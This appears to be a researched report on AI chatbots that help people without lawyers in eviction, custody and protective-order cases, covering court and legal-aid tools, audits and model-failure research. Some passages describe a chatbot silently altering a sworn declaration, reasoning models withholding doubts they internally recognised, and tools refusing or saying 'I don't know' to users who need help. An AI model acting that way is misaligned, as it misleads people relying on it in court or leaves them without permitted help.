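# Safe behaviour for AI tools that help people without lawyers in family, housing and protective-order cases

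## What do people without lawyers face in family, housing and protective-order cases?

A self-represented litigant is a person who takes part in a court case without a lawyer. American courts also use the term "pro se", and English courts use "litigant in person". In the United States, most tenants facing eviction and most people in family and protective-order cases have no lawyer. They increasingly ask AI tools what a court paper means, when they must answer it, what to write and which messages to bring to court. The harm from a wrong answer depends on the case. A tenant in Florida has five working days to respond to an eviction, a contested divorce can run for more than a year, and a person accused of abuse may get to speak to the judge only once.

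### How many people go without a lawyer, and why

Nobody has a full national count of people without lawyers, so researchers work from samples. Courts record lawyers in their own case-management software, and *How Many SRLs?* (Self-Represented Litigation Network, 2019) explains that each court would have to customise that software to use the standard counting method. The most often quoted figure, that three-quarters of American civil cases have at least one party without a lawyer, comes from *The Landscape of Civil Litigation in State Courts* (National Center for State Courts, 2015). It found a self-represented party, usually the defendant, in 76% of 925,344 cases that ended between July 2012 and June 2013 in ten urban counties. The data are thirteen years old and include no family cases.

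The best source on family cases is a 2018 study of eleven large urban courts by the National Center for State Courts. At least one side had no lawyer in 72% of 147,436 family cases that ended between July 2016 and June 2017, but the share ranged from 33% in one court to 86% in another.

Newer official figures are available for individual states. The Colorado Judicial Branch's *Cases and Parties without Attorney Representation in Civil Cases* (2026) reports that 76% of parties in family cases filed from July 2025 to June 2026 had no lawyer, and that neither side had one in 68% of those cases. In Colorado's county civil courts, 17% of the parties who brought a case had no lawyer, compared with 96% of those who had to answer one. Most of these county cases are debt collection, but they also include evictions and restraining orders, so the 96% is not the rate for evictions alone.

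In eviction cases, an average of 4% of tenants and 83% of landlords had a lawyer, according to *Eviction representation statistics for landlords and tenants absent special intervention* (2023), a table the National Coalition for a Civil Right to Counsel (NCCRC) last revised in October 2024. The coalition campaigns for publicly funded lawyers, but it cites a local study or data set for nearly every row. The simple average covers about forty cities, counties and states, mostly urban, and the share of tenants with a lawyer ranged from 0% in Maricopa County, Arizona, to 20% in Maine. The coalition warns that landlords outside the cities may use lawyers less.

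The most obvious reason people go without a lawyer is that they can't afford one. Representing one tenant costs $2,000 to $2,500 on average, according to *LSC Estimates $3.3-$4.1 Billion to Provide Legal Representation in All Eviction Cases*, from the Legal Services Corporation, which distributes federal money to legal aid groups. The federal constitution guarantees poor defendants a lawyer in criminal cases but provides no similarly broad right in civil cases. The Supreme Court declined to recognise such a right even for parents whose parental rights the state wants to end, as Pollock explains in *Right to Counsel*, a chapter of a 2026 housing advocates' guide. Cities and states can create the right, and NCCRC's *Tenant Right to Counsel* lists 28 places that have done so for tenants.

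Some people can afford a lawyer but choose not to hire one. The National Center for State Courts bases this point on *Cases Without Counsel* (Knowlton, Cornett and colleagues, 2016), an interview study of people who represented themselves in family court. Some thought they could get a satisfactory result alone, and others expected a lawyer to worsen the conflict with their former partner. An AI tool that answers every question with "see a lawyer" is therefore of little use to many of its users, who either cannot follow that advice or have already considered it.

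### Evictions

In an eviction case, the court decides whether a tenant must leave. The landlord has to prove the ground for eviction, most often unpaid rent, by a preponderance of the evidence. Under this standard, which is the ordinary one in civil cases, the judge must find the claim more likely true than not. Pollock points out that even when the tenant plainly owes the rent, the court still decides how long the tenant has to move, whether the landlord also gets a judgment for the money, and whether the eviction goes on the tenant's record.

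It all happens quickly. The Legal Services Corporation's *"Fast and Cheap" Evictions Help Fuel Housing Crisis, New LSC Brief Finds* compares the laws of 56 states and territories on eviction for unpaid rent. The median time between summons and hearing was five days, and in eleven states a tenant could lose the home as little as two weeks after missing a payment. (The brief's data on filing fees date from January 2021, and some states may have changed their rules since.)

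The most common serious problem is missing the deadline to file an answer. Florida tenants have five days after they receive the summons, not counting weekends and legal holidays, to file a written answer, according to *Residential Eviction FAQs* from the Sarasota Clerk, a Florida court office. If a tenant doesn't file one, the landlord may ask for a default and obtain a final judgment without the judge hearing the tenant's side. Florida law also requires a tenant with any defence other than payment to deposit the rent with the court in the same five days, or to ask the court to set the amount. A tenant who does neither loses the defence. A general account of "how to respond to an eviction" that omitted this rule could seem complete and still lead a Florida tenant to lose the case.

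Pollock estimates that in most places over half of tenants never respond to or take part in their eviction cases. ACLU's *No Eviction Without Representation* gives a similar figure and attributes it to work, childcare, distrust of the courts and tenants not knowing what defences they have. Many tenants move out when they get the first notice, although it is not a court order.

Lawyers seem to make default much less likely. NCCRC reports that in Philadelphia, 1.7% of tenants with a lawyer lost by default, compared with 35.5% of those without. Some of that gap is surely selection, since tenants who have found a lawyer have already done something about their case. Kansas City's figures allow a fairer comparison because they cover all filings. In the first three years after the city gave tenants a right to a lawyer, the share of evictions that ended in default fell from 45.9% to 37.5%. That change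 is much smaller than the Philadelphia gap, and it may have other causes too.

Tenants who come to court often meet the landlord's lawyer in the hallway and face pressure to sign an agreement before they see the judge. According to the Legal Services Corporation, an eviction filing stays on a tenant's record and can deter future landlords even if the judge dismisses the case.

### Family cases

Family courts grant divorces, divide property, set child support and decide where children live and who makes decisions for them. About half of the cases in the National Center for State Courts' sample involved minor children. In custody disputes, the judge decides which arrangement serves the child's best interests. States list factors to consider, such as each parent's care of the child so far, any violence and the child's ties to school and home, but the judge largely decides how to weigh them.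 Disputed facts have to be more likely true than not. A higher standard, clear and convincing evidence, applies in the much rarer cases where the state seeks to end a parent's rights.

These cases leave more time than evictions do. Three-quarters of those in the sample ended within 263 days, though a quarter of the contested ones took longer than 370. But parents can have less time than the slower pace suggests, because judges commonly make temporary custody orders early on. If a child has settled into one home for eight months, the judge has a reason to keep that arrangement. After the final order, a parent who wants a different arrangement must usually show that circumstances have changed substantially since, and not having known what to bring to the hearing doesn't count as such a change.

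In the sample, cases with a self-represented party were less likely to reach a final judgment and more likely to be dismissed. The researchers did not establish why. Some couples reconcile or give up on the case, but people without lawyers also told interviewers that they struggled with forms, knowing what to do at each stage, and gathering and presenting evidence. Trouble with evidence can decide the case, because a judge cannot consider relevant facts that are never presented.

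### Protective orders

A protective order, also called a restraining order, forbids one person from contacting, approaching or harming another. It can also temporarily decide who stays in the home and who has the children. It is a civil order, but breaking it can be a crime, so someone under an order may be arrested for texting an apology.

A protective-order case usually has two steps. First, the person seeking protection, called the petitioner, files a sworn account, and a judge may grant a temporary order the same day. This order is ex parte, meaning the judge decides after hearing only one side, and the judge looks for signs of immediate danger. A full hearing for both sides follows, within two or three weeks in many states. At that hearing the petitioner must prove the abuse, in most states by a preponderance of the evidence, which means showing that it more likely than not happened.

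The closest study of protective-order hearings is *Judges in Lawyerless Courts* (Carpenter, Shanahan and colleagues, 2022). The researchers watched 357 hearings in three unnamed American jurisdictions and took verbatim notes. The legal question was usually simple: did the defendant do something that caused or threatened harm to the petitioner, and do the two have the kind of relationship the law requires? Usually neither side had a lawyer, but domestic violence agencies helped petitioners fill in the forms and sat with them in court. Defendants had no free legal help from the court or anyone attached to it, filed nothing in writing, and could respond only by speaking at the hearing.

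Official guidance tells judges to explain the process and draw out the facts. Carpenter and colleagues expected to see much more of this in the two jurisdictions that trained their judges to do it than in the third, which did not. In all three, they found judges who used jargon, sometimes refused to explain it, relied on the written petition and tightly controlled what else people could present. "You don't answer my questions and you won't get heard at all," one judge told two people without lawyers. The study covered only eleven judges, so it cannot show how common this is nationally. Still, where judges work this way, an incident the petitioner left out of the petition may never come up, and a defendant may not get to give a long prepared speech.

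Mistakes in protective-order cases can seriously harm either side. If the judge refuses the order, a person in danger goes home without protection, possibly after the other side has learned of the request. If the judge grants an order based on a false or muddled account, someone may lose their home and contact with their children, at least until the full hearing. Many of the orders made after a hearing also trigger a federal ban on having a gun, and in many states a finding of domestic violence counts against a parent in a later custody case.

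### Evidence, and the duty to tell the truth

Much of what matters in these cases happened at home, with nobody else present. The evidence is what the two sides say and what is on their phones, such as text messages, voicemails, photographs of a bruise or a mouldy wall, a recording of a quarrel, or a screenshot of a rent payment. A few legal concepts govern how this evidence reaches the judge.

A declaration is a written statement of facts that its author swears or affirms to be true. An affidavit is a declaration sworn before a notary or other official. Courts use declarations in place of live testimony for many early decisions, including ex parte orders, so a judge may have only a few paragraphs written by a frightened person. Declarations are hard to write well. *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* (Lou and Shin, 2026) describes an experiment with a mock online court in which lay people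 and lawyers wrote up claims from the same facts. The lay people were worse at reporting legally relevant details, and retired judges who did not know who had written the claims rated theirs lower overall, although there were exceptions both ways.

Hearsay is a statement that someone made outside the hearing and that a party offers to prove what it asserts. Courts generally exclude it because the other side cannot question the person who made it. A neighbour's letter saying "I heard him threaten her" is hearsay, so the neighbour should testify at the hearing instead. The rule has many exceptions. An especially important one here is that a party may generally use the opponent's own words as evidence against them. For example, a tenant can use a landlord's text admitting that the boiler is broken.

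Authentication means showing the court that a piece of evidence is what the party offering it says it is. The standard is low. For a screenshot of messages, the recipient's testimony about whose number it is and how they took the screenshot is often enough. If the other side disputes it, the original digital file (the "native file") is much stronger evidence, because it contains hidden data on time and device. The National Center for State Courts mentions informal family-court trials in Alaska, Oregon and Idaho, in which parents can put their position to the judge without the usual rules of evidence.

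Anyone who signs a court paper is responsible for what it says, no matter who or what drafted it. A declaration is usually made "under penalty of perjury", so a deliberate lie in it about something important is a crime. For other filings in federal civil cases, Rule 11 treats a signature as certifying that the signer has made reasonable inquiries and that the factual claims have or are likely to have support. Many states have a similar rule, and these rules also bind people without lawyers. If a chatbot changes "he pushed past me" to "he pushed me" in a woman's declaration and she signs it, she has sworn to the second version. If the other side exposes the change, the judge may stop believing the rest of the declaration.

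### Where AI tools come in

Anyone who helps a self-represented litigant has to deal with the distinction between legal information and legal advice. Legal information is a general account of rules, forms, deadlines and options that is the same for anyone who asks, for example, that a tenant in a particular county has five days to answer. Legal advice applies the law to one person's facts and recommends what to do, such as telling a tenant to raise the landlord's failure to fix a broken boiler as a defence. Court staff may give information but not advice, though states disagree about what counts as advice.

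A language model is a computer program that has learned patterns from an enormous amount of text and writes by repeatedly predicting the next small piece. Further training makes it good at answering questions, but the text it predicts can still be false. A model may produce a hallucination, an invented statement presented as fact, and judges have already received filings from self-represented litigants that cite court cases that do not exist. A general-purpose chatbot, such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, is a consumer product that runs on a language model and takes any question from anyone, without being tailored to a particular court. A court-help tool is an assistant that a court, legal aid group or public legal education body provides for people with legal problems, usually for one place and with answers drawn from material the provider has chosen. Specialised tools are not always better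 than general ones. Markovich (2026), in *Scaling Justice*, writes that the leading general models now routinely beat expensive legal chatbots from a year or two earlier at explaining procedure and next steps. Markovich heads a trade association for legal technology and cites only limited testing, but fairly points out that without an imperfect tool, many of these users would have no help at all.

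## How do the help tools run by courts and legal aid groups work?

Most court-help tools that run on a language model use retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). The system looks up passages in documents the provider has approved, and the model then writes its answer from those passages. Legal Aid of North Carolina, which gives free legal help to people on low incomes, built its Legal Information Assistant (LIA) this way. LIA is a chatbot on the group's website that covers eviction, custody, domestic violence and other civil matters.

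### Answers from approved documents

Legal Aid of North Carolina built its help tool, LIA, from the self-help guides already on its website, according to its *LANC Innovation Lab Project Overview* (2025). Staff turned the guides into Word files sorted by legal topic and uploaded them to a platform run by LawDroid, a legal technology company. They update LIA's information by editing a Word file, without programming. When Hurricane Helene hit the west of the state in autumn 2024, they added disaster relief information to LIA within a few days.

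Suppose a tenant types "got eviction paper what do i do". The software searches the documents for relevant passages. In most RAG systems, a separate program has already turned each passage into a long list of numbers that represents its meaning. It does the same with the question and picks the passages whose numbers are closest to the question's. A passage on "summary ejectment", North Carolina's legal term for eviction, can therefore match a question about getting "kicked out", even though the two phrases share no words.

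The system then gives the language model the question, the best few passages and standing instructions, such as to use plain words and rely only on these passages. The model writes the answer, and LIA adds links to self-help guides, legal clinics and the group's other services. LIA first ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o and had moved to Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet by June 2025. The documents stayed the same because LawDroid's platform works with any model.

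Legal Aid of North Carolina instructs LIA to answer "I don't know" if nothing in the documents fits the question. It chose this rule partly to protect itself from liability, and concedes that the caution may frustrate people who want more detail.

Each step can still fail. The search may pick a passage about commercial leases for someone who rents a flat, or a guide may be out of date. The model may also add something from its training that appears in none of the passages. An instruction to use only the passages is just more text for the model to process, and models did not always follow it in Alaska, where LawDroid also built the courts' chatbot. Legal Aid of North Carolina therefore goes too far when it describes LIA as a closed system that avoids hallucinations.

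### Guided interviews

Before language models, courts already had online tools called guided interviews. A guided interview asks questions that court staff or lawyers have written in advance as a decision tree, so each answer determines the next question. Users usually answer by clicking buttons or filling in short boxes. An interview for tenants might first ask whether the paper they received came from the court or only from the landlord, because the time limit for filing an answer starts only with the court's paper. At the end, the software copies the user's answers into the right form.

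The same user answers always lead to the same result, so staff can check every path through the tool before the public uses it. Nobody can check every possible exchange with a chatbot that accepts any question and writes a new reply each time.

Some courts use guided interviews for protective orders. Alaska's court page *Domestic Violence, Stalking or Sexual Assault* offers an "electronic wizard", with paper forms for anyone who prefers them. Arizona's AZPOINT is free, works on a phone and prepares petitions for orders of protection and injunctions against harassment. It keeps an unfinished petition for 90 days, and the slide deck *AZ POINT Screenshots* recommends using that time to talk to a victim advocate or legal advocate.

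A guided interview works only for situations its writers thought of, and users have to recognise their situation among the choices. Someone who wonders whether forty texts a day from a former partner count as harassment may not get past the first screen. That person could at least ask a chatbot in their own words.

### Alaska's probate assistant

The Alaska Virtual Assistant (AVA) is a chatbot that the state's courts released in January 2026. It covers only probate, the court process for passing on a dead person's property. Its history is evidence about how hard these tools are to build, but it provides little direct evidence about eviction or custody.

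NBC News' *Alaska's court system built an AI chatbot. It didn’t go smoothly* (2026) gives a full account of the chatbot project. Stacey Marz, the court system's administrative director, wanted a cheap counterpart to Alaska's family law helpline, where court employees give free guidance on matters from divorce to protective orders. The National Center for State Courts provided an initial grant and advice, and LawDroid built the tool. The project was supposed to take three months, but by the start of 2026 it had taken more than fifteen.

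Much of the delay came from false answers. Aubrie Souza, a consultant at the National Center, said the chatbot hallucinated whichever model they used, even though it was supposed to draw only on its approved material. When testers asked where to get legal help, it referred them to the alumni network of Alaska's law school, but Alaska has no law school. Such errors matter because a tool falls back on referrals when it cannot help.

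In response, staff rewrote the court's probate guidance as pairs of questions and answers to control the material more tightly, according to Cyberjustice Laboratory's *AI as a Gateway to Justice*, a summary of a webinar with the developers. They also had AVA ask users questions. If a user asks "Do I need to go to court?", AVA first asks about the type of probate and the value of the estate. The team compared ChatGPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, according to Runyon's *Chatbots for justice* (2025). Both models are now several generations old. Newer models may well stay closer to their documents, but a court would have to test that for itself.

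The team wrote 91 questions to test AVA. According to Court Leader's Advantage (2026), a podcast for court managers, they recorded each answer and judged its accuracy and clarity, and LawDroid then made corrections. The full test took too long to repeat because a person had to check every answer, so the team cut it to 16 questions according to NBC, or 15 according to the podcast. They chose some questions that AVA had previously got wrong, some complicated ones and some basic ones that people were likely to ask often.

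The short list is useful for catching old mistakes when the model changes, but too short to measure how often AVA is wrong. A chatbot that gets one question in ten wrong would still have about an 18% chance of answering all 16 questions correctly if they were picked at random. With 91 questions, that chance would be close to zero.

The wording of test questions also matters, because a tool that does well on questions worded like a lawyer's could still fail the people it is for. The short list in Court Leader's *AVA Test Questions* (2026) begins "My mom died and I don't know what to do." It also includes a question from someone who thinks their brother forced their mother to sign her will. The longer list has several questions that sound more like a lawyer's, such as which venue to file an estate case in.

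Tests with users also changed AVA's tone. Early versions offered condolences, but the developers removed most of them after users said they were tired of hearing that everyone was sorry for their loss. Users of other tools may welcome sympathy, as Legal Aid of North Carolina reports high ratings for LIA's sympathetic replies to messages such as "I'm overwhelmed during my case".

The main cost was labour. Under one technical setup, twenty questions to AVA cost about 11 cents. Drawing partly on this project, Runyon advises other courts to set aside at least 30% of one employee's time for the documents and for reviewing answers, and 30% of another's for the technical work. That work continues after launch because AI companies keep replacing the models these tools run on.

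Marz had said that a tool like this needed to be "100% accurate". The court gave up on matching what its human facilitators do because Marz wasn't confident that a chatbot's answers would be accurate and complete enough. The released version carries a warning that it may make mistakes, so it also falls short of the original accuracy standard.

In Alaska Court System's *Alaska Virtual Assistant (AVA) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs)*, the court lists what AVA will not do. It will not:

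- give legal advice or tell users what to do in their case
- predict what will happen
- represent anyone or file documents
- review a will, a draft or a completed form
- answer questions about other kinds of case or other states' laws

Each answer links to the court pages it is based on. The court tells users to check those pages and not to type in names, addresses or financial details. It keeps transcripts of the questions and answers and may ask an outside organisation to audit them and publish a report. The court does not appear to have published any figures on use or errors since the launch.

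### Tools for tenants and parents

LIA has been live since July 2024. Legal Aid of North Carolina's overview reports more than 15,000 conversations by June 2025, with about 2,000 users a month. In November, Legal Aid of North Carolina (2025) announced a new version with a voice assistant and put the first year's total at more than 50,000. The two figures are hard to reconcile unless the group changed how it counts. Both measure demand and would include conversations in which LIA gave someone a wrong deadline.

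The group brought in Keith Porcaro, a law professor at Duke University, to find out how well LIA worked. His students audited the tool's first six months of user sessions. The group let Duke publish the report and used the findings to improve the tool.

The same class then audited a chatbot that deals mainly with family cases. Nevada's courts offer it on their self-help website, which covers topics including divorce, custody, child support and guardianship. In *Technology and Justice*, the state's chief justice, Herndon (2025), writes that the chatbot works in more than 50 languages. *Audit Report for Nevada Self-Help Chatbot*, by Porcaro, D'Antuono and colleagues (2026), examines how it handles family and probate questions. The team worked in partnership with the courts' administrative office.

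Duke Law's *Making AI Legal Self-Help Tools More Useful* (2026) reports that the class rated the chatbot's answers in 1,462 real user sessions on a five-point scale. About 46% of answers got the top rating, "helpful and actionable", which meant they were correct and included a next step the user could take. About 1% got the bottom rating, "harmful", which meant they were wrong or misleading and could hurt someone who followed them.

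If the one per cent figure applies to sessions, it means around fifteen in this sample. The auditors also found that the chatbot needed to recognise high-risk situations better and give more specific suggestions in them, such as calling 911 or child protective services. An average over all questions can hide this weakness, since most people who ask about a custody form are not in danger.

Porcaro doubts that anyone has found the right balance between the many people a tool helps and the few it harms. Markovich quotes Claudia Johnson of Western Washington University, who reminds organisations that they owe their users a duty of care and that knowingly leaving mistakes uncorrected can have legal consequences. A provider can avoid learning about mistakes by never reviewing its answers, but those mistakes still harm its users.

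In New York City, a chatbot called Roxanne helps tenants get repairs. Housing Court Answers, a tenant help group, and the legal technology company Josef launched it with Sateesh Nori, a former housing lawyer. It focuses on repairs because the city's right to a lawyer in eviction cases does not extend to repair cases. In Law360's *NYU Law Professor On His AI-Powered Tenants' Rights Bot*, Nori recalls a housing judge who tried a hundred ways to get a bad answer and failed. That is encouraging, but a judge knows which facts matter and how to phrase a question. A tenant with no heating may not mention that the landlord has already taken them to court.

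### The tool with 99% accuracy

Beagle+, a chatbot for everyday legal problems in British Columbia, has the highest reported accuracy. People's Law School, a public legal education body there, launched it in February 2024 with the software company Tangowork. Runyon reports that the team reached 99% accuracy in legal conversations by repeatedly testing and refining the tool.

According to the Cyberjustice Laboratory's summary, the chatbot was 70% accurate in its first trials, which used the older model GPT-3.5, and 90% accurate with GPT-4. The rest of the improvement came from better retrieval, filters on the answers and review by people with legal knowledge. The team also fixed a mistake in which the chatbot agreed with the common but false belief that private car sales are always final.

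So the 99% is the developers' own figure. Neither account explains how many questions the developers used, who marked the answers or whether an answer that left out something important counted as accurate. The steady improvement is believable, but the final figure is weak evidence of how well Beagle+ would answer someone else's questions.

Even a sound accuracy score can be misleading. Nevada's chatbot avoided harmful answers about 99% of the time, yet fewer than half of its answers were both correct and clear about what to do next. The only other published measure for Beagle+ is that 79% of the users who responded found it helpful. Users can judge whether an answer was clear and kind, but many cannot tell whether it was right.

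### The Litigant Portal and Courtroom5

Free Law Project, an American nonprofit, is building the Litigant Portal, which combines a guided interview with a chatbot. The portal takes users through one legal situation at a time and helps them prepare the court forms. They can follow a path by clicking buttons or ask an AI assistant, and both use the same content from the court. *A Summer of Site Visits* (Frank, 2026) describes work on paths for evictions in Columbus, Ohio (for both tenants and landlords), traffic tickets in Arizona and adult name changes in North Dakota. The portal was still in development in October 2026, so it had no results from live use.

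Frank spent the summer watching people in the partner courts, and the visits changed the design. The draft used the word "guilty", but Arizona's traffic courts find people "responsible", so the team switched to the term users would hear in court. Court staff also pointed out how often people have lost their ticket, so the path now covers them too. In the Columbus eviction court, legal aid had a table outside the courtroom and the court provided guides, but many tenants inside still did not know where to stand or whether they could bring up problems such as mould.

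Offering both the buttons and the assistant on the same content makes sense because someone with twenty minutes until a hearing can use the buttons, while someone who can't tell which button applies can ask the assistant. The court also has only one set of rules to keep up to date, although staff will still have to check the assistant's answers against them.

Courtroom5 is a company, so its app falls outside the definition of a court-help tool, but the app is meant for the same people. It has been available free inside ChatGPT since September 2026. *Courtroom5 Launches ChatGPT Enterprise Plugin* (Ebron, 2026) describes three functions. The first uses the user's story to suggest which legal claims may apply, which court handles them and what to do first. The second calculates deadlines, and the third picks the two or three most important next steps in a case already under way. The app covers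 landlord–tenant disputes and family matters, among others, but excludes criminal, immigration and bankruptcy cases.

The Courtroom5 app has the advantage of offering help in ChatGPT, where people already ask their questions. It gives guidance in all 50 states, but at launch its deadline calculator covered only 15. ChatGPT may also answer from its general knowledge without using the app, so Ebron, a co-founder of the company, advises users to mention Courtroom5 by name. Someone in a hurry may not notice the difference and trust a date that the calculator never produced. Ebron gives no test results, and the company also sells a fuller service to the same users.

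The tools that people can already use differ most in who has checked them.

| Tool | What it covers | Where answers come from | Testing | Route to other help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AVA | Probate in Alaska | The court's own probate pages | The team's own 91 questions, later 15 or 16 | Court self-help pages |
| LIA | Civil matters in North Carolina, including eviction, custody and domestic violence | Guides approved by legal aid staff | Duke audit of the first six months; users' star ratings | Legal clinics and the group's own services |
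| Nevada's chatbot | Family law and probate | The courts' self-help information | Duke audit: 46% helpful and actionable, 1% harmful | Referrals, which the auditors wanted to be more specific |
| Beagle+ | Everyday legal problems in British Columbia | People's Law School's web pages | The developers' own figure of 99% accuracy | Links to other resources |
| Courtroom5's app | Most civil matters in all 50 states; deadlines in 15 at launch | The company's tools, or ChatGPT's general knowledge | No results in the launch announcement | None in the launch announcement |

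The most trustworthy figures come from Nevada, where outsiders rated real conversations and published an unflattering result. Beagle+ has the best headline figures, and a court might be right to choose it, but there is much less evidence to support that choice.

### Colorado's recommendations

In March 2026, the Colorado courts posted recommendations from a subcommittee on AI and self-represented parties. Colorado Judicial Branch's *Outline of Issues* (2026), dated 16 February, is a working paper that in places reads like members' notes to one another. It is not binding, but it is specific enough to compare with existing tools.

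The subcommittee wants each tool to answer a defined set of questions for a defined place and to decline the rest. Licensed attorneys would approve everything in its documents, and pages would expire if nobody reviewed them in time. The model would never state the law from its training alone. The tool would show the source for every legal claim, and software would check that each case or statute exists and supports the claim before the user sees the answer.

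Other recommendations concern the conversation itself. Before answering, the tool should check that it has enough facts. If someone asks about a deadline, for example, it could ask which county the case is in and when the papers arrived. It should give warnings specific to the task instead of repeating a general disclaimer, and present options with their drawbacks instead of steering people towards one. The subcommittee worries that a tool designed to get the best outcome might push a tenant to settle even if that tenant, knowing all the facts, would choose to fight.

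After launch, attorneys would regularly review a sample of answers, including a larger share of those about eviction, garnishment (taking a debt out of someone's wages or bank account) and protective orders. Users could ask for a person to review any answer, and would not have to give a reason. A named attorney would have the power to switch off a feature that failed, and the provider would regularly publish its error rates.

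AVA and LIA already follow much of the advice on scope and sources. Reviewing answers after launch is harder. Legal Aid of North Carolina's reviewers look at user sessions only occasionally, and Alaska's team found it too much work to keep checking 91 test answers. Having attorneys review a meaningful share of live conversations would take far more work, and the subcommittee does not estimate the cost.

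Some of the recommendations also conflict. The subcommittee wants permanent logs of what a tool told each user, so that someone can trace errors later. It also wants tools to get consent before keeping any identifying legal information after a session, and treats privacy as close to an absolute limit in domestic violence and housing cases. Removing names from the logs would help, but an account of a violent incident can still identify the people involved.

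### Questions outside the tool's scope

A narrow scope makes a tool easier to check, but legal problems often extend beyond that scope. Suppose a man lived with his mother in a rented flat in Anchorage, and after her death the landlord tells him to leave. AVA can explain what happens to her car and bank account, but it can't answer questions about the eviction, which is probably more urgent. A New York tenant who asks Roxanne about mould may also have an eviction case that depends partly on the mould.

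People often don't know which category their problem belongs to. Porcaro points out that they bring messy, emotional and incomplete stories, and that working out what kind of case they have can be the help they need. The Colorado subcommittee seems to recognise this, since it also wants tools to raise rights and defences that users don't know to ask about. That is hard to do if a tool must keep strictly to a set list of questions.

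When a court-help tool refuses to answer, many users will put the same question to ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini. The subcommittee calls these chatbots the "path of least resistance" and warns that people will choose them over a court's tool that requires an account or a long form. Refusing protects the provider from giving a wrong answer, but the user may then get one from a general-purpose chatbot that has none of the court's approved documents. The user may also get a good answer, because general models have improved so much. The subcommittee asks for research that compares how cases turn out for people who use each kind of tool. Until that research is done, the case for strict refusal rests mainly on how much harm a wrong answer could do.

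When a tool refuses to answer, the subcommittee wants it to connect the user to a suitable person, such as a legal aid attorney or a member of the court's self-help staff. "A disclaimer is not an effective referral," it writes. For a tenant with court papers, a useful referral would name an office that handles evictions and warn that the time to answer may already be running. But many people look for help when offices are closed, which is partly why Legal Aid of North Carolina built LIA. A referral on a Friday night may reach only an answering machine, leaving the tenant to spend the weekend not knowing what the papers mean.

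## How do language models go wrong when people without legal training ask for help?

Researchers usually test language models on legal questions that someone with legal training has already prepared by ordering the facts, removing irrelevant ones and making clear what stage the case has reached. A tenant typing on a phone the night before a hearing does none of this. Lou and Shin argue that scores on these tests therefore show the best a model can do. Models may do much worse with the messages that self-represented litigants write, and hardly anyone has measured this.

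They also worry that the gap could grow if AI companies train models to do better on tidy questions, because most of the benefit may go to people whose lawyers can write such questions.

### An experiment with typos and scenery

Lou and Shin tested three small OpenAI models (GPT-4.1-mini, GPT-4.1-nano and GPT-4o-mini) on 100 English multiple-choice questions from LEXam, a set of test questions based on law school exams. Then they made the questions messier. In some versions they added a typo every two, three or four words by dropping a letter, swapping two letters or replacing a letter with one from a neighbouring key. In others they added sentences describing beautiful scenery, either in blocks of 10 or 30 before and after the question, or two at a time between its sentences.

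The models were generally less accurate when typos or scenery were added. More typos did not always mean more mistakes, but the ranking of the three models changed, so the best model for a lawyer may not be the best for a tenant. The scenery was an easy test because it was obviously irrelevant to the case. Lou and Shin expect details that sound relevant, such as an old quarrel with the landlord over parking, to reduce accuracy more.

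The researchers treat these results as tentative. The sample is small, the models are small and now old, and no self-represented litigant wrote any of the questions. Most people also make far fewer typos than one in every second word, and a model can't ask what the user meant in a multiple-choice test. The experiment is a good reason to test tools on messy messages, but it can't show how much such messages worsen a current chatbot's answers.

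### A test with simulated clients

*DLawBench* (Zhang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence about newer models. It tested 26 of them on 461 disputes from published court decisions, 264 under Chinese law and 197 from American federal courts. For each dispute, legal experts wrote down what the client believed, in everyday words, and what the court found. A language model then played the client, and the model being tested could ask it up to ten questions before writing a legal analysis.

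GPT-5.5 performed best. It collected 84% of the facts, but scored only 58% for asking the follow-up questions the experts had listed and 56% for legal reasoning. On these two measures, Claude Opus 4.7 scored 36% and 44%, and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 40% and 47%.

Other language models did the grading, although human experts agreed with 95.5% of the 422 decisions they checked. The percentages should not be read as error rates for a tenant using a chatbot today, because federal courts hear hardly any evictions or custody disputes, the tested models could not look anything up, and companies have since released newer models.

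Models that were better at gathering facts were nearly always better at legal reasoning too, with a correlation of 0.94. Some of this correlation is built into the test, because a model can't reason well about a fact it never learned. Still, there is no sign in these results that companies have improved models' legal reasoning at the expense of their ability to deal with clients.

### Buried facts

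A language model can miss the most important fact in a long message. For example, a tenant might write eight paragraphs about mould, a broken lift and a rude landlord, and mention in the fifth that "some guy taped papers to the door last Tuesday". Those papers may have set a deadline for filing an answer. If the model misses that sentence, it may offer a letter about the mould while the tenant loses the case by default.

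Lou and Shin cite a 2024 experiment by Liu and colleagues in which models used information at the beginning or end of a long text much better than information in the middle. People without lawyers often put the important information in the middle. In a survey about federal civil cases, chief judges and court clerks complained that important facts get lost in unreadable stories.

Current models are probably better at finding such facts, since GPT-5.5 collected most of them, but they have more trouble working out what the facts mean for the case. Zhang and colleagues found that, in a dispute over performance pay, Claude Opus 4.6 covered 95% of the facts but handled only 10% of them correctly. The client believed the employer had underpaid wages, and the model based its analysis on that belief without first checking whether the client was entitled to the bonus.

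### Missing facts

A mother asks, "Can I move to Ohio with my son?" The answer may depend on whether a court has already made a custody order, what the order says about moving, and where her son has been living. If the model assumes there is no order and tells her she can go, she may violate an existing order by moving.

*What Prompts Don't Say* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) studied the instructions that software developers write for products such as a travel assistant. It tested whether a model would do something useful, such as give a summary first, when the developer had forgotten to ask for it. In 41.1% of cases, the model did so almost every time. Lou and Shin misread this figure as how often models silently fill in omitted facts. It measures how often models reliably guess what a developer wants, not how often they invent facts about a user's life.

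In the study, models were worse at guessing requirements that apply only in certain situations, and behaviour that nobody had asked for was about twice as likely to deteriorate sharply when a company updated its model. A court-help tool that happens to ask tenants which county they live in may therefore stop asking after an update, unless its developers require it to ask.

Lou and Shin also report that training models to reason makes them 24% worse at abstaining, which means withholding a definite answer when there isn't enough information for one. The figure comes from *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025), which tested 20 models on more than 35,000 questions that had no definite answer, such as how much medicine to give a dog whose weight isn't stated. The figure is correct, but it is an average for only two reasoning models, each compared with the ordinary model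 it was made from. Both reasoning models are now old, and tests that gave OpenAI's o1 more room to reason had mixed results.

These models' written reasoning often contained doubts that were missing from their final answers. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) reports a similar pattern, in which reasoning models could internally recognise that a problem had no solution but did not report this. This suggests that training could fix part of the problem, and *Abstain-R1* (2026) gives examples of a model trained to point out missing information. In one example, ordinary models picked a side based on stereotypes about rich and poor families, although the question contained nothing about how involved the parents were.

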